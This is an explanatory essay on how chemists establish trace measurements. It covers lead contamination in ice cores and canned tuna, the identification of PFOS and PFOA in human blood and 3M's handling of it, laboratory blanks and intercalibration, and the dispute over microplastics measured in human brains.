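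Lead from the equipment hardly affected the measurements of modern snow. Snow from 1964–65 contained 210 nanograms of lead per kilogram, so a 50-kilogram sample held 10,500 nanograms, and the 150 nanograms of contamination equaled about 1.4% of that. Ice from about 800 BC contained less than 1 nanogram per kilogram, or less than 50 in the whole sample, so more lead probably came from the equipment than from the ice. Because the amount of contamination was uncertain, the researchers could give only an upper limit for the lead in this ice. In the layers between, lead rose from 11 nanograms per kilogram in the 1750s to 160 in 1963.

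To test whether dustier air had brought the extra lead, Murozumi and his colleagues also measured calcium, which comes mostly from clay dust, and sodium, which comes mostly from sea salt. Neither increased over the two centuries. By their calculation, dust and salt could supply only about a three-hundredth of the lead in modern snow. The often-quoted 300-fold rise depends partly on this calculation, since the ice measurements alone show only that lead rose more than 200-fold.

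The timing of the increase also matches the growth of industry. Lead in the snow rose about fourfold between 1750 and 1940, as smelting expanded, and by another factor of two or three after 1940, as more cars burned leaded petrol. But each sample covered about a year and a half, and winter snow holds more lead than summer snow, so samples with an extra winter gave values that were too high. The curve is therefore too uneven to date the changes closely.

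### The dispute over old ice

In 1975 and 1977 a rival group published two series of lead measurements from Greenland ice cores covering 1200 to 1910. The group reported averages of 70 and 45 nanograms of lead per kilogram of ice, with no increase over those seven centuries. It concluded that most of this lead was natural, perhaps from volcanoes, and that about a third of the excess lead in modern snow was natural too. It also objected that the 800 BC ice came from the melting edge of the ice sheet, where water might have washed the lead out.

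Both sides agreed that industry was adding a great deal of lead, but they disagreed about how much had been there before industry. If industry supplied 70% of the lead in modern snow, it had roughly tripled the natural amount. If it supplied 99.7%, it had multiplied the natural amount by about 300.

Unnoticed contamination could produce a lower estimate of the increase in lead. Suppose ancient ice holds 1 nanogram of lead per kilogram and modern snow holds 210, and careless handling adds 45 to each. The readings would be 46 and 255, so a 210-fold increase would look less than sixfold.

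Ng and Patterson tested this with old cores from an archive. They first washed the outside of a core, as the rival group had done, and measured 108 nanograms of lead per kilogram in the meltwater. Then, instead of washing, they chiselled off four to six layers, each a few millimetres thick, from the outside inwards, and analysed each layer separately.

The outer surface of the Greenland ice cores held about a million nanograms of lead per kilogram. The centre of the best sample, which was 5,000 years old, held 1.4 nanograms per kilogram. If the centre had been clean, the lead concentration should have levelled off towards it. The concentration kept falling instead, so some contamination had reached the centre, and 1.4 was an upper limit on the lead originally in the ice. Potassium nearly levelled off in the same cores, which suggests that its original concentration was close to the value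 at the centre.

Ng and Patterson (1981), in *Natural concentrations of lead in ancient Arctic and Antarctic ice*, rejected the values of 45 and 70. Their cores were older than the ice that gave those values, and the Greenland cores were dirtier because they came from a hole filled with diesel fuel and solvent. Even so, their result makes it hard to believe that 45 to 70 nanograms was natural in the Middle Ages, because natural lead would have had to rise more than thirtyfold after the ancient ice formed and then stay level for 700 years. That doesn't fit Ng's estimates of the sources, in which dust, volcanoes and sea spray together released about 4,000 tonnes of lead a year, while industry released about 400,000.

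Ng accepted that the worry about melting was valid in general, but this ice still had plausible carbon dates and normal amounts of salt and dust, so water had probably not moved much through it. The Camp Century cores also came from the interior, not the melting edge, and even their slightly contaminated centres held very little lead, which made the objection less important. Later teams confirmed the Greenland results, according to Rosman and Chisholm.

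Cleaner measurements showed that lead pollution in Antarctica had risen less than Patterson had estimated. In 1979 the French glaciologist Claude Boutron and a colleague reported a steady 26 picograms of lead per gram of Antarctic snow and called it natural. Ng and Patterson rejected that figure as well and claimed that lead there had risen at least tenfold in a century. Boutron then spent six months in Patterson's laboratory. In *The occurrence of lead in Antarctic recent snow*, Boutron and Patterson (1983) reported 16 to 200 picograms per gram on the outside of new snow cores but only 1 to 5 at the centre. Prehistoric ice held about 1.7. Most earlier Antarctic figures, including Boutron's, were therefore too high, and lead could have risen no more than two or three times.

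The prehistoric ice also had about 1 picogram per gram more lead than its dust could account for, and volcanoes and sea spray could not supply all of the excess.

### How contaminated samples set the "natural" level

In 1965 the usual view was that industry had no more than doubled the lead in people's surroundings. Patterson blamed this view on poor analyses of prehistoric samples, in which much of the reported lead had come from the laboratory. He distinguished the *typical* level in modern people from the *natural* level before industry, and Caltech's October 1965 magazine article *Lead* gives his estimate that the typical level was about 100 times the natural one. He inferred this from the behaviour of chemically similar metals, because nobody had yet reliably measured natural levels in the body.

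Inaccurate measurements of fresh tuna hid how much lead canning added. American fisheries laboratories had found 400 nanograms of lead per gram in fresh albacore and 700 in canned, so canning seemed to less than double the amount. *Lead in Albacore* (Settle and Patterson, 1980) reported 0.3 nanograms per gram in fresh fish and 1,400 in canned, more than 4,000 times as much. The main source was the lead solder that sealed the cans. When a fisheries laboratory analysed fresh tuna that Caltech had prepared, it found 20 nanograms per gram. This suggests that most of its usual 400 got in while its staff were preparing the fish, although its analysis still added far more lead than the fish contained.

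Fresh tuna was not a perfect baseline either, because industrial lead had already polluted the surface of the sea. Settle and Patterson put the lead in canned tuna at 10,000 times the natural concentration. They also found about 500 times as much lead in modern American skeletons as in the bones of Peruvians who had lived 1,800 years earlier, which meant that Patterson's 1965 estimate had been too low.

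The same mistake affected research on health. Settle and Patterson pointed out that the reagents, the nutrients and even the untreated control groups in laboratory studies contained far more lead than would occur naturally. An experiment that seemed to compare cells with and without lead was comparing cells that had a lot of lead with cells that had more, so it could miss any harm that the control group had already suffered.

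### Tracing lead to petrol

Lead ores of different ages have different isotope ratios, and smelting or burning the lead hardly changes them. Petrol therefore carries the ratio of the ores its lead came from. Murozumi and Patterson published these ratios from their early work:

| Source of lead | Lead-206 ÷ lead-207 |
|---|---|
| West Coast gasoline | 1.145 |
| West Coast snow | 1.144 |
| West Coast air | 1.154 |
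| West Coast seawater | 1.161 |
| Old sediment off the West Coast | 1.197 |
| Greenland snow | 1.177 |
| East Coast gasoline | 1.186 |

In this table, the lead in West Coast snow and gasoline matches almost exactly in isotopic composition, while the lead in air differs from that in gasoline by about a sixth of the gap between gasoline and old sediment. This is good evidence that gasoline was the main source, though Caltech's magazine overstated the match when it called the lead in Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and Mount Lassen snow isotopically identical.

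A ratio between two others can come from more than one mixture. The lead in Greenland snow, with a ratio of 1.177, could have come from a mixture of gasolines from the two coasts, as Murozumi and Patterson suggested, or equally from West Coast gasoline mixed with old natural lead. Isotopes alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but later concentration measurements rule out the second, because natural lead made up well under 1% of the lead in modern Greenland snow.

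If there are only two sources, the ratio also shows how much each contributed. Rosman and Chisholm put natural dust at 1.25 and petrol at 1.07. Snow that fell in Antarctica in 1982–83 came out halfway between them, at 1.16:

**share from petrol = (1.25 − 1.16) ÷ (1.25 − 1.07) = 0.5**

They conclude that at least half the lead came from human activity. Half is a minimum because other industrial lead with a ratio closer to that of dust would have changed the result less. The figure is consistent with the two- to threefold rise that Boutron and Patterson had allowed for.

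None of this could show how much of the lead in a person's blood came from petrol. People also take in lead from food, water and paint, and the same ore can supply both paint and petrol. To separate these sources, European researchers had the idea in 1973 of changing the lead isotopes in a whole region's petrol and leaving the other sources alone, according to *Lead in petrol. The isotopic lead experiment*, a summary from the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy.

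*A Clear Case Against Lead in Petrol* (McGinty, 1982), an article in New Scientist, describes an experiment in Turin and the surrounding parts of Piedmont. For almost two years between 1977 and 1979, petrol sold there contained lead from the Broken Hill mine in Australia, which has an unusual ratio of lead-206 to lead-207. Researchers then tracked the ratio in local people's blood. If the ratio fell by 0.10 in petrol and by 0.02 in blood, for example, about a fifth of the lead in the blood would have come from the local petrol.

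An estimate of this kind is likely to be too low. The skeleton stores lead for years and slowly releases it into the blood, so some of the lead in people's blood during the experiment came from petrol burned earlier. Food and dust from outside the region also contained petrol lead with the old isotope ratio, which the researchers could not distinguish from non-petrol lead.

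## How were fluorinated compounds found in human blood?

In 1968, Donald Taves of the University of Rochester found organic fluorine in human serum, the liquid that remains when blood clots. He used a furnace and a fluoride electrode, and was trying to settle an argument about ordinary fluoride. The best-known account of PFAS in human blood begins in 1997, when Kris Hansen, a chemist at the American manufacturer 3M, used a mass spectrometer to test blood from people who had never worked for the company. She kept finding PFOS, a fluorinated compound that 3M made, according to ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024).

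### Two values for the same blood

In the 1950s American cities were adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. Leon Singer and Wallace Armstrong at the University of Minnesota wanted to know how much fluoride was in people's blood, and in 1959 they published a method that began by burning the serum to ash. They found about the same amount in people from cities whose water had very different fluoride levels, and concluded that the body keeps its fluoride level steady. Taves doubted this because he expected blood levels to rise and fall with intake.

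*The Discovery and Analysis of PFAS ('Forever Chemicals') in Human Blood* (Travis, 2024) traces how the dispute developed. Singer and Armstrong worked on a second method, which needed no ashing and collected fluoride as it diffused out of the sample. Taves visited their laboratory some time after 1963 and remembers a technician reporting that the values were still lower than those from the older method. Singer responded by letting the samples diffuse for longer. Taves thought this was a mistake, because extra time should add nothing once all the fluoride has left the sample, so any further rise must come from some other substance. His own group later checked its version of the method by leaving samples for up to 158 hours, and the readings did not rise with time.

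In 1966 Taves reported that the accepted value for fluoride in human serum was up to ten times too high. Singer and Armstrong replied that their two methods worked on different principles and gave similar results, so each supported the other. This would normally be a good argument, but if Taves remembers correctly, they had adjusted one method until its results came closer to the other's.

Taves could explain the high readings from diffusion, but he could find nothing wrong with the ashing. His own measurements gave about 1 micromole of fluoride per litre of serum, while Singer and Armstrong's ashing gave 7.5. In March 1968 he suggested that both values were right, because burning released fluorine that had been in the serum in another form. In serum from his own blood, 80–90% of the fluorine became measurable only after ashing. When he separated the serum in an electric field, this fluorine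 moved with albumin, a blood protein, and separately from the free fluoride. He proposed that it was part of a large, stable fluorocarbon molecule. By 1980 Singer agreed, and Ophaug and Singer described the existence of two forms as generally accepted.

### Why the sample had to burn

A fluoride electrode detects fluoride ions, which are charged fluorine atoms moving freely in solution. It doesn't detect the fluorine in PFAS because those atoms are attached to carbon by very strong bonds. Acid at room temperature doesn't break these bonds, so the diffusion method misses PFAS even when it works properly.

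Taves's doctoral student Warren Guy heated plasma (the liquid part of unclotted blood) to 600°C for two to four hours. The heat broke bonds between carbon and fluorine, and fluoride stayed behind in the ash. He also measured an unburned portion of the same plasma, and subtracted:

**organic fluorine = fluoride after ashing − fluoride before ashing**

For blood donors in Rochester, the average was about 2.5 micromoles per litre after ashing and 0.9 before, which leaves 1.6 for organic fluorine. Guy and colleagues made the same calculation for all 106 people in their 1975 study:

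| City | People | Fluoride in water (parts per million) | Free fluoride in plasma (micromoles per litre) | Organic fluorine in plasma (micromoles per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albany, New York | 30 | under 0.1 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Rochester, New York | 30 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| Corpus Christi, Texas | 12 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Hillsboro, Texas | 4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Andrews, Texas | 30 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

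Free fluoride rose with the fluoride in the water, as Taves had expected, but organic fluorine did not. Organic fluorine exceeded free fluoride in every city except Andrews, so a method that measured both together could easily hide the effect of the water. There was therefore no need to assume that the body controlled fluoride as tightly as Singer and Armstrong had inferred.

Subtracting one reading from another gives an imprecise result when the difference is small compared with the readings. The only two people with little or no apparent organic fluorine both lived in Andrews, and both had more than 7 micromoles of free fluoride per litre. Suppose a person's true values are 7.0 micromoles per litre of free fluoride and 8.1 after ashing, and each reading has an error of 6.6%, the group's figure for its larger samples. The errors are about 0.46 and 0.53, which combine to 0.7, so the estimate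 of organic fluorine is 1.1 ± 0.7. With errors that large, the two people in Andrews may have had as much organic fluorine as their neighbours.

Ashing also lost fluorine because some compounds evaporated from the open crucible before they broke down. The researchers recovered less than 1% of the fluorine from the most volatile compounds. When they burned pure PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid, another 3M product), they recovered only 21% of its fluorine. Their totals could therefore be well below the true amount, depending on which compounds were in the blood.

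### Twenty litres of plasma

To identify the compound, Guy and Taves needed far more of it than any one person could supply, so they pooled 20 litres of plasma from blood banks. They removed the free fluoride and other small molecules by dialysis, freeze-dried the rest, extracted it with methanol, and passed the extract through two separating columns. This concentrated the organic fluorine more than 2,000-fold, but the purest portion contained only about 60 micrograms of fluorine. As a check, they put cow plasma through the same steps and found a trace of organic fluorine, but not in the fractions where the main human compound appeared.

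Wallace Brey, a chemist at the University of Florida, analysed this portion by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). In a strong magnetic field, fluorine nuclei absorb radio waves at a frequency that depends slightly on the atoms around them. Chemists express the difference between this frequency and that of a reference compound in parts per million of frequency, not concentration. The reference was CFC-11, the gas Lovelock had measured in Ireland. Brey had so little material that he added together at least 15,000 scans in each run. With 2.5 seconds between scans, one run took more than ten hours.

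The spectrum showed a chain of carbon atoms carrying fluorine, with some other chemical group at one end. PFOA has this structure, so Brey compared the two:

| Position of the fluorine | Compound from blood | PFOA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last carbon of the chain | −81.0 | −82.6 | 1.6 |
| Next-to-last carbon | −126.0 | −127.6 | 1.6 |
| Carbon beside the end group | −114.3 | −120.2 | 5.9 |

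Brey had kept the reference compound separate from the samples, which accounted for a constant difference of about 2 parts per million. The peak at −114.3 differed by about 4 parts per million more. Since the rest of the chain matched, this extra difference suggested a different end group.

Guy and colleagues wrote that the end group could be an ester or an amide, two common modifications of an acid like PFOA, or possibly a sulfonic acid. PFOS (perfluorooctanesulfonic acid) has a sulfonic acid there, so their list included the right answer. When they presented the work, an audience member pointed out that methanol reacts very rapidly with fluorinated acids to form methyl esters. They had used methanol in the last three purification steps and for the NMR sample, and they agreed that the spectrum was consistent with a methyl ester. The odd peak could therefore have come from PFOA that had reacted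 with methanol in the laboratory, which gave them a simple reason to prefer PFOA. Running PFOS as a second standard might have settled the matter, but PFOA is the only comparison compound in their table.

### The match at 3M

Guy telephoned 3M on 14 August 1975, shortly before he and his colleagues presented their results at a meeting of the American Chemical Society. He had learned that the company's fluorinated acids were used as surfactants and asked whether they were in Scotchgard, its stain repellent for fabrics. G. H. Crawford, one of the 3M employees on the call, wrote in a memo afterwards, "We plead ignorance." Crawford told Guy that Scotchgard was a polymer, and suggested testing plasma from somewhere like New Guinea, where people had little contact with such products. He also recommended that a 3M chemist, Richard Newmark, look at Brey's spectrum. According to the environmental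 magazine Ensia (2018), Taves recalled that he never got a straight answer about Scotchgard.

In September, Newmark compared the spectrum with those of PFOA, PFOS and related compounds. On 6 November he told colleagues that PFOS matched. Its spectrum had a peak at −114.2, almost exactly where the academics had found their unexplained peak. An NMR match like this is strong evidence, and later work showed that he was right. Unlike Brey, he had a collection of his employer's compounds to compare with. Decades later, outside chemists also lacked reference compounds when they studied PFAS whose structures the makers had not disclosed.

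Travis writes that 3M did not tell Guy and Taves about Newmark's finding. Nearly six weeks after it, in December 1975, 3M representatives visited Rochester and agreed with them that the company would try to isolate and identify the organic fluorine. By October 1976, 3M had found 50 to 1,000 times the normal level of organic fluorine in some of its own employees. Guy gave a lecture on PFOA in human plasma in 1977, and in 1979 he still thought the main compound was probably derived from PFOA. Travis suggests that Guy's belief probably suited 3M, which was almost certainly the only manufacturer of PFOS.

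The evidence that lawyers were behind the silence is weaker. An internal 3M chronology contains a claim, under 1979, that company lawyers urged the laboratory not to reveal that the compound was PFOS, and it lists Newmark as the source. According to ProPublica, the claim comes from notes Hansen took when she met him in 1998, so it is one employee's recollection after about two decades, written down by another. When ProPublica's reporter telephoned Newmark, by then in his eighties, he could not remember Hansen or anything about PFOS.

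### Gas chromatography and blood from rural China

Between 1978 and 1981, 3M's chemists published several methods for measuring fluorinated compounds in blood. They wanted to use gas chromatography, which requires a vapour, but compounds such as PFOA and PFOS do not evaporate easily enough. Jon Belisle and Donald Hagen found two ways around this problem.

In 1978 researchers burned the sample in an oxygen bomb, a sealed steel vessel filled with oxygen. Nothing could escape, so they recovered about 95% of the fluorine in PFOA. They then converted the released fluoride into a volatile silicon compound, which they measured. Like ashing, this method gave the total organic fluorine without identifying the compounds.

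In 1980 they measured PFOA without breaking the molecule apart. They converted it into its methyl ester, which evaporates, and measured that with an electron capture detector, which Lovelock had invented. The method could detect 15 parts per billion of PFOA in plasma. Travis notes that the conversion does not work well for sulfonates such as PFOS, so the published method measured PFOA, which Guy and Taves had named, but missed PFOS, which Newmark had matched.

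3M also obtained serum from eight people in a rural Chinese commune who were unlikely to have come into contact with its products, much as Crawford had suggested for New Guinea. Belisle used the oxygen bomb and found organic fluorine in all eight, averaging about 11 parts per billion. In his 1981 paper, he wrote that there was no conclusive evidence that the organic fluorine in human blood came mainly from industry.

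His measurements gave some support to the opposite view. Nine Minnesota residents, tested by the same method, had averaged 22 parts per billion, twice the Chinese average. The groups were small, but an industrial source would produce lower levels in people with less exposure. Measuring total organic fluorine also can't show whether Chinese and American blood contained the same fluorinated compounds.

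A draft of the paper includes a better argument, about which compound was in the blood. Ashing captures 21% of the fluorine in PFOA, and the oxygen bomb captures more than 90%. If most of the organic fluorine in American blood were PFOA, the bomb should have given results more than four times as high as ashing. But the averages were almost equal, at 22 and 26 parts per billion, so Belisle reasoned that a significant part of the fluorine was not from PFOA. The reasoning was sound, although the two methods had been used on different people's blood. 3M had already had more direct evidence for over four years, from Newmark's comparison, which the draft does not mention.

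In an internal memo, Belisle's colleague Ober (1980) called the Chinese data novel and worth publishing but objected to the paper's tone. He advised against using the paper "defensively" and recommended deleting most of two pages about where the fluorine came from. In a postscript, he added that he had since learned that a specific goal of the paper was to refute Guy and Taves on the identity of the compound. He warned that answering their overstatement with another would probably not help.

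### Measuring the molecule whole

In the 1990s chemists combined liquid chromatography with tandem mass spectrometry, and no longer had to burn PFAS or convert them into something volatile. The hard part was joining the two machines, because liquid leaves the first under pressure and the second works in a vacuum. Electrospray, a way of turning dissolved molecules into ions, solved this. The method that Hansen's team used for PFOS works as follows:

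1. The chemist takes half a millilitre of serum and adds a salt whose positive ions pair up with the negative PFOS ions. The pairs dissolve in an organic solvent, which the chemist separates from the serum and evaporates. The residue goes into methanol.
2. A pump pushes the extract through a narrow column five centimetres long, in a mixture of water and methanol. The share of methanol rises from 45% to 90%, and different compounds leave the column at different times.
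3. The liquid comes out of a fine tube held at a few thousand volts and breaks into charged droplets. The solvent evaporates, leaving whole PFOS ions, which pass into the vacuum.
4. The first mass filter lets through only ions with a mass of 499, the mass of PFOS without one hydrogen atom.
5. These ions collide with gas and break into fragments.
6. The second filter lets through only fragments with a mass of 99, which consist of sulphur, oxygen and one fluorine atom.
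7. A detector counts the fragments, and the chemist compares the count with those from samples containing known amounts of PFOS.

Another substance could be mistaken for PFOS only if it left the column at the same time, had the same mass and broke into a fragment of the same mass. This occasionally happened with the PFOS fragment of mass 80, which an unidentified substance in tissue from some animals also produced. The team therefore used the fragment of mass 99, which made the test more selective but less sensitive, because the fragment of mass 80 can give a stronger signal.

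### The search for clean blood

In 1997, Hansen's boss at 3M, Jim Johnson, asked her to find out whether an outside laboratory had made a mistake. The laboratory had been measuring PFOS in the blood of factory workers and comparing it with Red Cross blood, which it assumed contained no PFOS, but it kept finding a contaminant in the Red Cross blood. Hansen found PFOS in that blood too, and then in samples from every supplier 3M used. Johnson later told ProPublica that he had identified PFOS in blood-bank blood in the 1970s and had known she would find it, though he had not told her at the time.

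Hansen says her managers kept suggesting that her equipment was contaminated. This was reasonable at first, given how easily stray lead had misled chemists. She cleaned the laboratory, tested her syringes, bags and tubes, and repeated the work at the offices of the company that made the spectrometers, and got the same result. By then she had analysed blood from hundreds of people, but as long as every sample tested positive, nobody could completely rule out a source of PFOS in the procedure.

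In 1998 a 3M epidemiologist gave Hansen some vials of blood to test. When she reported finding PFOS, he told her that the blood came from his horse. As she remembers it, he seemed to think that this discredited her method. In 1971 Taves had reported finding no organic fluorine in horses or ten other kinds of animal, but his method could not detect less than 0.3 micromoles per litre. PFOS is about 65% fluorine by weight, so he could have missed PFOS at levels up to roughly 9 parts per billion. Hansen's team later found PFOS in eagles, chickens, cows and pigs. In laboratory rats, the level tended to be higher when their feed contained more fish meal, which suggested that PFOS was moving through the food chain.

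She needed human blood without PFOS, so she tested old samples and samples from remote places. Samples from a Michigan study of 1969–71 contained it, as did Swedish samples from 1971 and even 1957, a year after Scotchgard went on sale. Some samples from rural China from the 1980s and 1990s had no trace of it, and neither did blood from before 3M made PFOS. These negative results answered the objection about equipment, because contaminated equipment would have affected those samples too. They also answered, at least for this compound, the question Belisle's paper had left open of whether the source was natural, because a natural source would have existed before 3M did.

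### Announcement and publication

In May 2000, under pressure from the US Environmental Protection Agency, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals, and told the press that it had found PFOS in blood banks. A senior executive called the finding a "complete surprise". Newmark had made his match more than 24 years earlier, though the executive may not have known of the earlier work.

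Hansen, Clemen and colleagues, in *Compound-Specific, Quantitative Characterization of Organic Fluorochemicals in Biological Matrices*, published the new method in 2001 with results for 65 serum samples bought from American suppliers. They could not find any human serum free of the compounds to use as a blank, so they used rabbit serum. A draft of the paper gives these averages, in nanograms per millilitre, which is almost the same as parts per billion:

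| Compound | Average in serum | Organic fluorine it contains |
|---|---|---|
| PFOS | 33 | 22 |
| PFOA | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| PFHS, a shorter relative of PFOS | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| PFOSA, an amide related to PFOS | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Total | | about 31 |

The published figure for PFOS was somewhat lower, at 28.4 with a range of 6.7 to 81.5, according to a review by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency. Guy and Taves were right that PFOA was present, but there was several times as much PFOS.

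Hansen and colleagues noted that their total was close to the 26 parts per billion of organic fluorine that Guy's group had measured in 1975. Replacing the draft's PFOS value with the published one, and leaving the others unchanged, lowers the total to about 28, which is even closer. The agreement suggests that a few industrial compounds could account for most of what the older method had detected. This evidence is limited because ashing probably lost some of the fluorine, which would make the true 1975 total higher, and because the samples came from different people a quarter of a century apart. The draft recommends measuring both the individual compounds and the total organic fluorine in the same samples, which would show directly how much remained unidentified.

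By then academic scientists were looking for the same compounds in wildlife. Giesy, Kannan and Jones (2001) extended the search worldwide in *Global Biomonitoring of Perfluorinated Organics*. Kannan and Giesy also studied PFOS in bald eagles and in albatrosses, which spend most of their lives over the open ocean, far from factories and treated carpets.

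## How do scientists know that a trace measurement is real?

A reading above the detection limit shows that something produced a signal. The substance being measured may have been in the sample, it may have come from the laboratory, or a different substance may have produced the same signal. Chemists use several checks to tell these possibilities apart, and each check misses errors that another can catch.

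### Blanks and recovery

A procedural blank goes through the same steps as a real sample, so it reveals contamination only from those steps. A blank prepared in the laboratory can't show what got into the real samples on a ship or in an autopsy room.

Zurbrick, Morton and colleagues (2012), in *Intercalibration of Cd and Pb concentration measurements in the northwest Pacific Ocean*, compared how three American university laboratories measured lead in seawater. The laboratory at Santa Cruz had an average blank of 5.0 picomoles of lead per kilogram, while the other two had 2.0 and 1.3. (A picomole of lead weighs about 0.2 nanograms.) Most of the lead in the Santa Cruz blank came from reagents, and some came from instrument parts shared with other users. The laboratory's detection limit was 3.8 picomoles per kilogram, lower than its average blank. A low detection limit doesn't prove that a procedure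 is clean, because the limit depends on how much the blank varies, not on how large it is.

To find out how much of the substance a method loses, chemists add a known amount to a sample and see how much of it they get back:

**recovery = (result with the addition − result without it) ÷ amount added**

If a sample measures 30 units, and 70 after the chemist adds 50, the method has recovered 40 of the 50 added units, or 80%. But even a method with perfect recovery can report a substance that isn't there. If 10 of the original 30 units came from contamination, they would be in both readings and cancel out when the chemist subtracts one from the other.

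Checking a measurement with a second method helps if that method is prone to different errors, though the fluoride dispute showed that two different methods can both give results that are too high.

### Reference materials

The three seawater laboratories also tested themselves on water whose lead content other chemists had already established. The results are in picomoles per kilogram:

| Reference seawater | Accepted value | Florida State | Santa Cruz | Southern Mississippi |
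|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe S1 | 47.6 ± 2.4 | 44.3 | 49.9 | 49 |
| SAFe D2 | 27.7 ± 1.8 | 26.2 | 29.0 | 27.7 |
| NASS-5 | 38 ± 24 | 29.2 | 28 | 34 |

Only NASS-5 had an officially certified value, from the National Research Council of Canada. It was the easiest test to pass because its uncertainty was so wide that any result between 14 and 62 would have agreed with it. The SAFe values had much smaller uncertainties, but they were a consensus among laboratories, which can be wrong if most of the laboratories have the same contamination.

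In 1979 Clair Patterson wrote to the US commissioner of food and drugs that the agency's headquarters laboratory could not correctly measure lead in tuna, because its blanks were too high to measure concentrations below one part per million. Officials asked whether any other laboratory agreed with his results. According to Tilton, Patterson answered that majority vote doesn't decide scientific matters. The exchange led to a symposium on methods in 1981, and a few months later Patterson wrote that the headquarters laboratory now met his standards.

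### Comparing laboratories

In a blind comparison, an organiser sends portions of the same sample to several laboratories, which report their results without knowing the expected value. Marine chemists were comparing laboratories on shared samples by the 1970s. *Report on the ICES international intercalibration of mercury in seawater* (1978) describes a test in which 14 laboratories measured two samples, natural seawater with little mercury and seawater with mercury added. The laboratories agreed poorly on the natural sample and better on the other, probably because a little stray mercury matters less when the sample itself contains more. A laboratory that does well on a sample with added mercury may therefore still fail at the concentrations in the open sea.

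Laboratories' results improved with practice. By May 1979, 43 laboratories in 15 countries had returned data for the fourth round of comparisons of trace metals in seawater, and the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) reported substantial improvements in precision and agreement.

By the time of the 2012 study, the three American laboratories agreed on lead in Pacific seawater to within 15%. Each had sent its own cleaned bottles on a research cruise in 2002, and each later shared its water with the other two. The results for water from a depth of 170 metres, again in picomoles per kilogram, show why the exchange was useful:

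| Laboratory doing the analysis | Florida State's bottle | Santa Cruz's bottle | Southern Mississippi's bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State | 77.6 | 76.4 | 114.6 |
| Santa Cruz | 87.5 | 85.3 | 128.4 |
| Southern Mississippi | 89.6 | 88.6 | 130.6 |

All three laboratories found nearly 50% more lead in Southern Mississippi's bottle than in the others, so the extra lead was really in that water. It probably came from the bottle or got in while the crew was filling it. The differences between the laboratories' methods were much smaller: Florida State's results were 12–14% below Southern Mississippi's for every bottle. If each laboratory had analysed only its own bottle, they would have reported 77.6, 85.3 and 130.6, and nobody could have told how much of the difference came from sampling and how much from analysis.

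### Plastic in human brains

Research on plastic in human tissue doesn't yet have checks of this kind. The most prominent dispute is over *Bioaccumulation of microplastics in decedent human brains* (Nihart, Garcia and colleagues, 2025). The University of New Mexico group measured microplastics and smaller nanoplastics in organs from autopsies. In people who died in 2024, the median was 433 micrograms of plastic per gram of liver, 404 in kidney and 4,917 in the frontal cortex of the brain. The brain figure is about half a percent of the tissue by mass. The brain median was 3,345 in people who died in 2016, and 26,076 in 12 people with dementia. On average, about three-quarters of the plastic in the brain was polyethylene.

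The researchers dissolved half a gram of tissue in potassium hydroxide for at least three days and spun the liquid at high speed to collect the remaining solids. They then heated a milligram or two of this residue to 600°C, which breaks large molecules apart, and identified the fragments with a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer. This method is called pyrolysis gas chromatography–mass spectrometry. Software matched the fragments to 12 kinds of plastic, and the researchers scaled the result up to the whole sample.

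The researchers checked their measurements in several ways. Potassium hydroxide that had been through the centrifuge tubes showed no detectable plastic. The storage containers were mostly polypropylene, which made up only a small part of the plastic in the samples. The pathologists had cut the organs on polyethylene boards, but they had handled all the organs in much the same way, so the boards don't easily explain why the brain had so much more plastic than the other organs. Oklahoma State University also analysed five of the 2016 brain samples and got similar values.

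The check at Oklahoma State was only partly independent. It used the same method, and according to the paper's supplement, the five samples prepared for further tests had already been digested. If the digestion had left behind something that resembles plastic, both laboratories would have measured it.

### Could the polyethylene be fat?

Monikh, Materić and colleagues (2025), in *Matters arising*, argue that much of the apparent polyethylene was fat. Polyethylene is a long chain of carbon atoms, and heat breaks it into shorter chains. Fatty acids also contain long carbon chains and can produce some of the same fragments. The brain is much fattier than the liver or kidney, so fat that survived digestion of the samples could make the brain appear to contain more plastic.

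Nihart and his co-workers had acknowledged that fat could interfere. They also reported how much residue each organ left, which makes it possible to compare the plastic with the residue:

| | Liver | Kidney | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average residue from 500 mg of tissue | about 3 mg | about 3 mg | about 41 mg |
| Plastic in 500 mg, from the 2024 median | 0.22 mg | 0.20 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Plastic as a share of the residue | 7% | 7% | 6% |

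Each milligram of residue gave about the same plastic reading in all three organs. The brain's reading was more than ten times higher because the brain left about 14 times as much residue. Nihart and colleagues correctly describe the extra residue as proportional to the plastic they measured, but plastic accounts for only about 2 of the 38 extra milligrams. If a small, fixed share of any residue falsely registered as plastic, the results would show the same pattern. This comparison is rough because it combines averages with medians, but it supports the critics.

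The potassium hydroxide blank can't show whether fat was measured as plastic, because it contains no fat. The right control would be fatty tissue known to contain no plastic. The researchers later removed fats from the dementia samples with benzene, and the values fell, according to a footnote in the supplement. Some of the original signal in those samples therefore probably came from fat, unless the benzene also removed plastic.

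Some evidence also counts against the critics. Nihart and colleagues found no relationship between how completely a brain sample had dissolved and how much polyethylene it seemed to contain. If leftover fat were causing the signal, samples with more residue should tend to show more polyethylene. But repeat measurements of the same sample varied by about 25%, so the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship.

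The two sides also disagree about why the spectra from the brain samples showed few of the heavier fragments that would help distinguish polyethylene from fat. Monikh's group takes this as a sign of fat. Nihart's group suggests that the plastic had oxidised with age and no longer broke into such heavy fragments, in which case the method could even have underestimated the amount of plastic.

### Other objections and the reply

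The New Mexico group also examined residue from five brains by infrared spectroscopy, which identifies a material from the light it absorbs. This check used a different principle, but it couldn't test most of the claimed plastic because the particles were mostly under 200 nanometres long, and Monikh's group says the technique can't reliably detect anything smaller than about 500 nanometres. The researchers accepted a 60% match with a reference spectrum, but specialists usually require 80% or 90%. Matthew Campen, who led the study, later confirmed that three sets of images from this analysis were duplicates, according to The Transmitter's *spoonful of plastics in your brain paper has duplicated images*. Two outside researchers said the duplicates probably didn't affect the main findings, but that other problems with the methods may have led to an overestimate.

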